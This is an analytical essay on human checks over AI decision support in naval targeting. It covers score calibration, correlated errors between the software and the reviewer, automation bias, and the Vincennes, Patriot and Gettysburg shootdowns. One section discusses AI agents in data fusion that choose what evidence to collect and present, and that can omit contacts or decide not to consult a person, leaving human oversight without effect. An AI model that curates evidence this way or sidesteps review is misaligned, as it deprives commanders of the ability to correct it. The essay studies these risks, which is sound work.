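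These replies don't justify every human check. Against a supersonic missile, identifying the object and deciding what to do about it are nearly the same decision, and Montgomery's warning about Aegis crews who deliberate too long applies. The objection holds at the moment of firing, so the navy should exercise human judgement when it sets the rules and when it decides whether to switch the system to automatic. Keeping an officer at the console to approve what she cannot judge would slow the defence and leave her answerable for the result.

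## What is a human check worth when AI has selected the evidence?

A commander can correct a mistake only if the evidence she sees suggests there is one, and on a modern warship software has usually processed that evidence first. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, which draws on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, argues that these systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although they are commonly described as merely supporting human decisions. At sea, software can shape a decision in at least five ways before anyone makes it, and in each case the commander can catch some errors but not others.

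### Five ways to shape a decision in advance

Software can leave a contact out of the picture it gives a commander. Radar processing discards weak or irregular echoes as sea clutter, and a display may hide low-priority tracks to stay readable. The commander can catch an omission if another source reveals it, such as a lookout who reports a boat that isn't on the screen. If nobody else notices the boat, she has no reason to question the display. Amoroso and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", people's habit of building the best story they can from the information in front of them and treating missing information as if it didn't exist.

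Software also has to work out which reports from different sensors belong to the same object. If it splits one ship into two tracks, the commander may well notice two symbols moving in step. It is harder to notice when the software wrongly combines two ships. If it attaches a warship's radar signal to a fishing boat a mile away, the commander sees a single track with the fishing boat's position and the warship's emissions, and she would need the separate reports to discover the mistake.

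The US armed forces have a standard list of such faults for aircraft tracks. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) sets out eight qualities of a shared air picture: completeness, clarity, continuity, accuracy of position and movement, commonality between units, and the completeness, correctness and clarity of the identities. It links these qualities to results such as fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and "leakers" (attackers that get through). A picture can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, an officer can see at a glance whether any tracks lack an identity, but not whether the identities are correct.

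A person checking the AI's identification of a ship can catch an error if it clashes with something else she knows, such as when a ship labelled a fishing boat is making thirty knots. She will probably miss a wrong identity that fits the ship's course and speed. The error also affects how she interprets the ship's next moves, because a turn towards the destroyer looks like carelessness if she believes the ship is a merchant vessel and like an attack if she believes it is hostile.

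A score reduces several judgements to one number. Cambridge Pixel, for example, sells software that calculates an overall threat score for each target report in real time. The commander might question a score that jumps from 30 to 94 while the tracked ship holds its course, but a steady 94 gives her no such warning, even if it rests on a single faulty sensor. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), a law article about air and ground strikes, warns that relying too much on computed models can displace the contextual judgement needed to weigh harm to civilians. Similarly, an officer in the operations room might stop considering what the ship is doing and check only whether its score is high enough.

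Finally, software can rank the possible responses. The commander can reject a top-ranked course that would take her ship over a shoal, but she can't compare it with a response the software never generated. Amoroso and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people's later judgements stay close to the first proposal they see. An officer who dislikes the recommended intercept may therefore choose a slower intercept when a radio call would have been better.

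One early error can produce all the later ones. If the software has merged a warship's signal with a fishing boat's track, it may go on to label the boat hostile, give it a threat score of 94 and recommend an intercept. Because the track, label, score and recommendation all agree, the commander may take them for four independent pieces of evidence, although they all depend on the same mistaken merge.

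### What "94%" might mean

The score can be interpreted in several ways. In an invented example, 5 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, and the software flags 94% of the hostile ones and 6% of the harmless ones. The expected counts below are averages, so they include fractions.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.7 | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | 935.3 | 935.6 |
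| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The software catches 94% of hostile ships, but a flagged ship is hostile only about 7% of the time (4.7 out of 64.4). Harmless ships are so common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the hostile ships caught. The supplier could also truthfully advertise 94% accuracy, because the software classifies 940 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, although software that called every ship harmless would be 99.5% accurate.

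The commander wants to know how likely it is that the ship in front of her is hostile. A score gives her this only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 94% of contacts with a score of 94 turn out to be hostile. Testers can check calibration by grouping past contacts by score and finding out what each ship really was. To collect just 100 contacts with a score of 94, of which 94 should be hostile, they would need almost 19,000 contacts at the rate of hostile ships in the example, even if every hostile ship received that score.

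Exercises and simulations can supply examples of hostile ships more quickly, but they can also spoil the calibration. Suppose half the contacts in the training data were hostile, and a score of 94 meant a 94% probability that a contact was hostile. Evidence that produces this score is then 94/6, or about 16, times as likely to come from a hostile ship as from a harmless one. If only 5 in 1,000 ships at sea are hostile, the same evidence raises the odds from 5 to 995 to about 0.08 to 1, so a score of 94 from the same software now means a probability of about 7%.

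Even a score that is calibrated at sea may mislead a commander about a particular kind of ship. If 6 of every 100 ships that score 94 are harmless, all 6 could be fishing boats recovering their gear. A commander who suspects that she is looking at a fishing boat should then trust the score much less than its overall record would justify.

A navy could reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags a ship. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the standard formula for setting that threshold. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the software should flag a ship when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a hostile ship as from a harmless one, where p is the share of hostile ships. Here that ratio is 199. If the evidence for both groups follows bell curves of the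 same width, this threshold cuts the false alarms from about 60 to fewer than one, but the software then flags only about two of the five hostile ships.

The setting in the example therefore makes sense if missing an attacker is about 200 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A warship's crew might well agree with that weighting. But an officer who doesn't know that somebody chose it will take "hostile" to mean "probably hostile" when it means "worth checking".

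### What the reviewer adds

Suppose the commander reviews every flagged contact and approves all the hostile ones. If she uses other evidence, such as a lookout's report or a radio reply, she might also approve only 10% of the false alarms, or about 6 harmless ships. If she sees only the software's summary, she might approve 70% of them, or about 42. Roughly 44% of the contacts she approves are hostile in the first case and 10% in the second, though the records show human approval in both.

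The 10% and 70% are assumptions chosen to show the effect. Measured rates of deference vary with the task and the people. A rule against fully autonomous weapons would permit both kinds of review. The AI company Anthropic set such a rule for its language models in February 2026, and Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) warns that the rule may not be enough where software informs a human decision.

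Reviewing flagged contacts also does not catch the hostile ships that the software failed to flag. In the example, the software misses about one hostile ship for every 3,300 contacts, and that ship never reaches the commander for approval.

### Why a second judge may add little

Signal detection theory, a theory of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains why other evidence matters so much. It separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. For example, an officer who calls every ship hostile will catch every attacker, even if the officer cannot tell attackers from other ships.

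Sensitivity, written d′, is a judge's ability to tell hostile ships from others. Each ship gives the judge some impression of threat. Hostile ships make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within each group. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing, and one with a sensitivity of 5 is close to perfect. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 and no bias toward either answer is right about 84% of the time.

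In 1993 Sorkin and Dai, in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, treated a group of observers as a set of detectors. They showed how the best possible performance of the group depends on the number of observers, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between their observations. For two judges with sensitivities d1 and d2, the best possible combined sensitivity is

√[(d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)]

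Here r is the correlation between the software's errors and the commander's. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated, and close to 1 if both tend to misjudge the same ships in the same direction. The results below assume that the software and the commander each have a sensitivity of 2.

| | Sensitivity | Share of ships misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 2.00 | 16% |
| Two judges, r = 0 | 2.83 | 8% |
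| Two judges, r = 0.5 | 2.31 | 12% |
| Two judges, r = 0.9 | 2.05 | 15% |

The second judge halves the mistakes if her errors are unrelated to the first judge's, but removes hardly any if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, even though she is equally capable in both cases.

If the software is better than the commander, she can become superfluous at a much lower correlation. With sensitivities of 3 and 2, the formula gives exactly 3 when r is two-thirds, so her judgement adds nothing to the software's. (Above two-thirds the result rises again, but only because an ideal calculation would then count her suspicion as evidence that the ship is harmless, to cancel the error they share. No operations room would do that.)

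A check is independent if it doesn't make largely the same errors as the system, usually because it rests on other evidence. A lookout with binoculars can provide an independent check, and an officer who forms a view before seeing the system's label may provide a partial one. A second officer looking at the same track doesn't provide one, however experienced he is. It is doubtful whether an explanation from the software counts. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* criticises the belief that technical remedies such as explainable AI will solve the problems of decision support. An explanation could help the commander by revealing that a sensor had dropped out. But if it only describes how closely the ship's movements resemble an attack, and the track is wrong, it makes the error more persuasive.

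### How well people use a second opinion

The formula sets an upper limit because it assumes that someone weighs the two judgements perfectly. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how far people fall short of that limit. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue, sometimes alone and sometimes with an automated aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14".

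The aid raised people's sensitivity by 0.54 on average, but they still scored 0.29 lower than if they had followed the better judge, and 1.00 lower than the ideal combination. In the first experiment, people with the aid recognised 90% of the orange images and mistook 10% of the blue ones for orange. The aid alone would have recognised about 93% and mistaken about 7%.

People in Bartlett and McCarley's study did no better with the aid's strength ratings than without them. The researchers had told them only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, which is roughly what a commander learns from a score of 94 with no explanation. So calibrating a score may achieve little unless the navy also teaches its officers how to use it.

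Sorting coloured dots is very different from identifying ships, and the participants were not naval officers. But their task was easier than one in an operations room in one respect, because they saw each image for themselves and the experimenters generated the aid's errors separately from anything that made an image hard to judge. The shortfall therefore arose even though people had independent evidence. A commander who sees only the software's summary has the additional problem that their errors are correlated with the software's.

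Later experiments found similar shortfalls. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two more accurate aids improved people's ability to tell the cases apart. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used an aid very inefficiently when comparing faces. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper attributes this to people failing to rely on the aid more as it became more useful.

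This fault is the reverse of rubber-stamping. A navy that trained its officers only to distrust the software could lose much of the benefit of a good tool. Officers need to know when to distrust it, which again requires evidence from another source.

### Agents that choose what to look for

Most of the software described so far processes the data that sensors deliver. An AI agent based on a language model can also choose what to collect. It takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results and repeats until it assesses the goal as met. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that such agents leave human judgement without real effect in the parts of targeting where they are used. Her main concern is data fusion,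 the merging of many sources into one picture.

Her argument starts from four features that make agents useful:

- Initiative allows an agent to send a drone for another look, or to decide that it needn't ask a person.
- Interpretation allows it to reconcile conflicting reports and to work out what an instruction means.
- Goal-directed behaviour allows it to divide a commander's aim into smaller aims and reorder them as things change.
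- Memory allows it to use past cases, so it may treat two situations differently although they look identical to an observer.

On the destroyer, a commander might tell an agent to warn her of anything that threatens the ship. The agent would have to decide what counts as a threat, how much evidence is enough and when to interrupt her. With older software, the designers made those decisions in advance.

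Davidovic then proposes that human control requires, at a minimum, that a person's judgement form part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Data fusion often explains why a force struck one target and not another. She concludes that if AI agents fuse the data, their choices explain the result and this minimum is not met. She considers three objections.

The first objection is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that control needn't be present at every step, but replies that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans puts too much distance between the designers' intentions and the outcome. The second objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that the agent does too much too quickly for anyone to follow, so supervisors would need another AI tool and would be judging whether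 the agent was performing properly rather than whether the target was right.

The third objection is that a human still makes the final decision, which makes it the most important objection for decision support. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor decides to charge an innocent man, but the officer's selection of the evidence explains her mistake.

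The analogy is a good argument against the idea that making the final decision is enough for human control. It doesn't show that the problem is unique to agents, since a fixed filter or a careless analyst could leave out the alibi just as easily. It also doesn't show that the final judgement must be worthless, since a prosecutor can order her own enquiries and a commander can ask a lookout. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer with other evidence stopped about 54 of the 60 false alarms, and her judgement is clearly why nobody acted against those 54 ships. The reviewer with only the summary still stopped about 18. So the effect of human judgement is a matter of degree, and depends on what the person can find out.

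The reply about supervision also sets too high a standard for a check. A lookout who reports nets in the water has tested the agent's conclusion without following any of its reasoning. Davidovic's remedies are also hard to reconcile with her claim about initiative. She argues that the language model will interpret even explicit rules for when the agent must consult a person, yet she recommends building in parts that no language model interprets. If engineers can do that, they can reserve some decisions for people, for example by having the system alert the commander whenever two sensors disagree.

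The argument is strongest where AI agents control the sensors. A fixed filter discards the same kinds of echo every day, so a crew can learn what it leaves out. An agent that points the cameras and selects the intelligence reports also chooses the material a commander would use to check its work. Her second source may then share the agent's errors, even though it comes from a different sensor. The check is independent only if someone on her watch can direct at least one sensor without going through the agent.

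It is uncertain how soon navies will face this. Davidovic uses Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril, as her model, but says there is no public evidence that it relies on language-model agents. She does cite the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which plans agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban on agents in data fusion unrealistic and wants better testing, stronger oversight, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and less reliance on human approval as the main protection.

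*The Controllability Trap* (2026) starts from much the same observation but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It points out that an agent, unlike a drone following fixed waypoints, can misinterpret an instruction. It describes six ways control over agents can fail and proposes measures to prevent, detect and correct each, dividing duties among five kinds of institution. If those measures work, Davidovic's conclusion is too sweeping, but a written framework can't establish that they do.

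*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, is even more confident. It calls for agents to integrate information and present well-founded options sooner, while people keep meaningful control over the decisions with the greatest impact. Nobody has built the system yet, but the paper outlines a prototype and a simulated joint exercise, with naval patrol as a possible case study. Measuring only how quickly options reached the officers in that exercise would not answer Davidovic's objection. The organisers would also need to have the agents deliberately omit some contacts and count how many of those the officers found.

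## What do naval accidents show about reliance on processed data?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards their ship, although their Aegis system was recording a steady climb and a civilian code.

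Critics of decision support mostly worry that a commander will trust a wrong label, as Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003. The crew of the USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in 1988, when they misread data that the ship's combat system displayed correctly. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter partly because the ship's identification equipment had failed and the sailors on watch didn't know.

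### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the engagement for the US military from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Naval engineers could recover what the radar measured second by second and which controls most operators used, but not what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own displays.

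The Vincennes was already in a gun battle when Flight 655 took off at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser's helicopter had reported fire from Iranian patrol boats, and at 10:13 the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had opened fire on two groups of them.

| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew reported or later recalled |
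|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | A military code; possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Inbound F-14; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 | Some operators recall a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin soon after |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Several recall about 7,800, descending |

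Captain Will Rogers learned that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and reviewed the investigation, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers spent most of the time watching the boats, which Fogarty called the "wolf closest to the sled". A round had jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the operations room.

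At 10:21, Rogers's air-defence adviser told the task force commander that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no time to verify the adviser's report, so his approval added a second human decision but no new evidence. Rogers waited at 20 miles because his electronic warfare team had not detected a fighter's radar. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

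### The code and the altitude

An aircraft's transponder can answer an IFF challenge in several modes. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while a Mode II reply indicates a military aircraft. Flight 655 sent a single Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles struck, and Aegis recorded nothing else from it.

The identification supervisor also had a separate device that displayed IFF replies without always tying them to a track. It accepted replies only from a band of distances that he set by hand. He had set it for the area around Bandar Abbas, and the band did not move with the airliner as it flew out to sea. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The investigators thought the device might have picked up a reply from another aircraft, perhaps a military one still on the ground. The reply was Mode II, code 1100, which the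 ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuits, and another operator attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screens. One aircraft's signal had become part of another aircraft's record. People made this mistake by hand, but software can also make it when it merges sensor reports. The tag looked as reliable as the radar data beside it. Crist later called it a "positive, authoritative identification", though the code had appeared only briefly and did not return. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to maintain the air picture, challenged the aircraft again, got only a Mode III reply and remained certain that it was an F-14. When one officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

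The altitude reports are harder to explain. In the last half-minute or so before the decision, the coordinator reported over a voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the figures on his own console must have shown it climbing. Three other members of the watch supported his account, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard him say it, their accounts added little evidence to his.

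A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474 and then adopted the number 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. An operator who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data, and several men remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots when its true speed was about 380. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet when an operator selected it, so the reused number does not explain the 7,800 feet they remembered, which Crowe called the most puzzling error of the day.

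The ship's radio warnings to the airliner also included its correct altitude. Over three minutes, the sailors gave it as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, in line with the system's data, so anyone who listened to the warnings in order could have known that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew of the Vincennes took the airliner's failure to answer their radio challenges as a sign that it was hostile. An inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found that seven of the eleven challenges went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The other four gave the aircraft's ground speed, about 350 knots, while the pilots' instruments showed an airspeed of about 300, so the pilots may well have thought that the Americans were talking to someone else. Fogarty also found that the standard warnings didn't make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.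 The silence was therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, and the ship's own procedures had helped to cause it.

The crew's version then went up the chain of command. The ship's report later that day repeated the altitude of 7,800 feet, the descent and the military code. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with the investigation. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that the aircraft was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

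### Stress, screens or the gun battle?

Crist attributed the altitude error mainly to stress and expectation. He drew on the work of a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who had studied the crew's behaviour and described "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure how events will unfold rejects data that don't fit. The coordinator testified that he feared the boats were distracting the officers, so he used every gap on the circuit to remind them of the aircraft; he was reportedly yelling by the end.

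The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July holiday. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But these figures did not show the mix of traffic leaving Bandar Abbas, which was the sensible starting point for judging an aircraft from there. The airport's schedule for that Sunday listed ten civilian flights.

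Expectation explains the coordinator's error better than it explains why nobody caught it. Rogers relied on his air-defence adviser, an experienced officer who sat beside him at a console that would have shown the climb at a glance. The adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him to that seat from the usual air-defence post, which a less experienced officer then took over. Crist thought that this change had removed a second check on the reports.

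The design of the displays is another possible explanation. Rogers and his senior officers relied mainly on four large screens, none of which could show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as digits on a small read-out at each console, and Rogers routinely left those read-outs to operators who were better trained to read them. One large screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Rogers regarded an aircraft three or four miles from the centre as suspicious even though it was well inside the corridor.

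Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and asked for further work on how the displays separated vital data from the rest. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation's leaked findings blamed the operators. But Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing of Aegis operators. Operator error and display design are compatible explanations, because a tired sailor who has to compare a number with one he remembers from half a minute earlier is more likely to get the trend wrong than one who can see an arrow pointing up.

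Critics of Rogers argue that his aggressive pursuit of the gunboats earlier that morning put the ship in a position where an ordinary flight looked like part of an attack. The Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired, as Crowe acknowledged on television in 1992. Iran has always maintained that the United States acted recklessly. In his 1988 endorsement of the investigation, however, Crowe held Iran principally responsible because its boats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

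The pursuit helps to explain why Rogers had so little attention to spare and why he was so close to the airfield, but it can't explain how his crew came to report a climbing aircraft as descending. He had only seven minutes partly because of decisions that he and others had made before the airliner took off, and a better display would not have given him more time.

### Would correct information have changed the decision?

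The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about this. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single error had been decisive. Even without the F-14 tag, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe defended this by taking the clues one at a time. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code or none, and might prefer to fly in an air corridor, where he would be harder to recognise. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still come down and attack. Each point is fair, but weak clues can be strong together. Suppose an airliner is three times as likely as an attacker to climb steadily, and the same is true of sending only a civilian code and of staying inside a corridor. If the three clues are unrelated, an airliner is 27 times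 as likely as an attacker to show all of them.

The three clues would be related if an attacker were posing as an airliner, since a careful impostor would produce all of them. A commander who thinks this likely should discount them, as Crowe did. But the label "assumed hostile" then becomes almost impossible to remove in the time available, because by Crowe's reasoning only answering the radio or turning away would count for much in an airliner's favour.

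The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, did combine the clues. His ship was tracking the same aircraft on its own radar, and some of his sailors judged it to be a civilian flight. He decided that the aircraft was no threat because of its path past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of any fighter radar and the precedent of earlier flights. The published timeline doesn't record anyone passing this judgement to the Vincennes, though it has many deletions. The Sides was not in a gun battle and saw the aircraft from a different angle, so its captain's opinion was about as good an independent check as Rogers could have had.

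### Did the crew reject what the machine told them?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. They argue that the Navy built its use of Aegis around human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the system could do it alone, and training material warns them that the equipment may be faulty. They say Aegis worked correctly, but the crew did not accept its output because they were under extreme stress and had learned to be sceptical of the system.

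The reading is right about the altitude and the civilian code, but the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian goes too far. Crowe noted in his endorsement that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Operators entered the identity shown on the screen, first as "assumed enemy" and then as "F-14", so the wrong conclusion came from them even though the system held good evidence.

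The crew probably did not distrust the evidence either. A person has to look at a machine's output before rejecting it, and the air-defence adviser apparently never looked. He trusted his colleagues and assumed they had. Teaching an officer to have more faith in Aegis will therefore not help if its figures never reach him.

Even with these corrections, the case shows that more human judgement is not always safer. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of tactical information. The sailors responsible for interpreting the radar data for the captain replaced correct figures with wrong ones.

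But letting the system decide might not have saved Flight 655. The airliner had left a military airfield, was closing on a steady bearing and gave no friendly reply, and the crew, following procedure, had already labelled it an assumed enemy. An Aegis doctrine statement written around those properties could have matched the airliner and triggered a launch even if nobody had misread the data. A captain who checked the altitude, transponder code and air corridor himself would have had a better chance of getting it right than the automatic rule or a captain relying on the crew's spoken reports.

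### Patriot crews and the opposite mistake

The Army's Patriot system is a useful comparison to Aegis because, as Kahn and colleagues show, it gives its crews much the same choices, from identifying tracks by hand to letting the system launch unless someone stops it.

The two services took different approaches. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics described the crews' training as rote drills that gave little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a phrase that Kahn and colleagues quote.

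During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died, including a US Navy pilot. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In some of these incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm each engagement. Operators confirmed engagements against wrongly identified tracks, so human approval did not prevent the errors.

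Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. But a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures. It criticised Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy as badly suited to the mission.

A handful of accidents fifteen years apart may be too few to support the contrast between a trusting Army and a sceptical Navy. Both services have used these systems successfully for decades, and we can't tell which policy produces fewer mistakes without knowing how often crews correctly accepted or corrected an identification. The comparison does show that a service can't remove the risk by moving responsibility from the machine to the operator, or back again.

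### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had responded to American air strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. As Navy jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg fired at two of them. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

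CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power institute, points out that all the aircraft and ships involved had modern IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network American forces use to share tracks. But the equipment was unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on IFF replies that were out of date, failed to appear or did not match the right track. Link 16 had failed several times in the preceding days and hours. The ship's radar coverage was also reduced while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too.

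The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew then identified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile.

An invented example shows how much the hidden fault mattered. Suppose that working IFF equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from an enemy missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, because only 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply. If a fault cuts the reply rate from friendly aircraft to 50%, silence is only twice as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. The operator sees the same blank space in both cases. Unless the display shows whether the equipment is working properly,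 he may treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive.

Someone outside the Gettysburg noticed the error, but only in the same minute as the shooting. According to Air Force Times, the carrier strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to The War Zone, people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

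A complete explanation of the accident has to include both the crew and the equipment. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little readiness on the cruiser to speak up and correct others, and poor cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the equipment. The training problem was real, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Senior officers also told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

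The Gettysburg investigators judged the ship's captain more severely than Fogarty had judged Rogers. Fogarty considered the information that Rogers used and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain, and concluded that his decision was wrong and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. If Fogarty had applied the later standard, the altitude on the console beside Rogers would have counted against Rogers. Crowe objected to such a standard because a captain in battle can't check every item his team reports. That is true, but a captain could still check the two or three items on which a missile launch depends.

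### Three errors, one weakness

| Case | What the processed data showed | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A correct climb and civilian code, beside a wrong tag | Acted on the tag and on spoken reports |
| Patriot, 2003 | A wrong classification | Accepted it |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets as "unknown", with IFF replies missing | Assumed that the IFF equipment was working |

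In each case the crew treated a label as an observation. "Assumed enemy" and "unknown" describe how little a crew knows about an aircraft, but the crews used both to support decisions to fire. Once a label was on the screen, nobody had to say what evidence supported it or when someone had last checked it.

Spoken reports made things worse on the two cruisers. A voice circuit carries one message at a time, and people can talk over each other or miss a call. On the Vincennes, so many operators joined the command circuit that its quality fell and the crew had to switch to another. An officer who hears that the altitude is falling also can't tell whether the speaker has just read it from a screen, remembered it or heard it from someone else.

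A second source of evidence was nearby in both naval accidents and could have prevented them. The captain of the Sides had come to the right conclusion, and somebody on the Truman's staff could see friendly tracks, but neither judgement reached the officer with the firing key in time. A navy that wants an independent check therefore has to arrange how the person making it will interrupt a launch.

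The remedies differ more than the weaknesses. The crew of the Vincennes needed to give the system's data more weight, while the Patriot operators needed to give a classification less weight. On the Gettysburg, the right amount of trust depended on a fault the crew didn't know about. A general instruction to trust or distrust the software would have helped one crew and harmed another.

### What carries over to machine learning

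Machine learning did not cause any of these accidents. Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 used rules that people had written, and the published accounts of the Gettysburg accident describe ordinary equipment and software faults and human error. A navy therefore can't use these accidents to estimate how often a learned model will misidentify a ship, or which ships it will confuse. Accident reports are also a poor guide to how often any system makes errors, because nobody opens an inquiry when a sailor simply corrects a wrong label.

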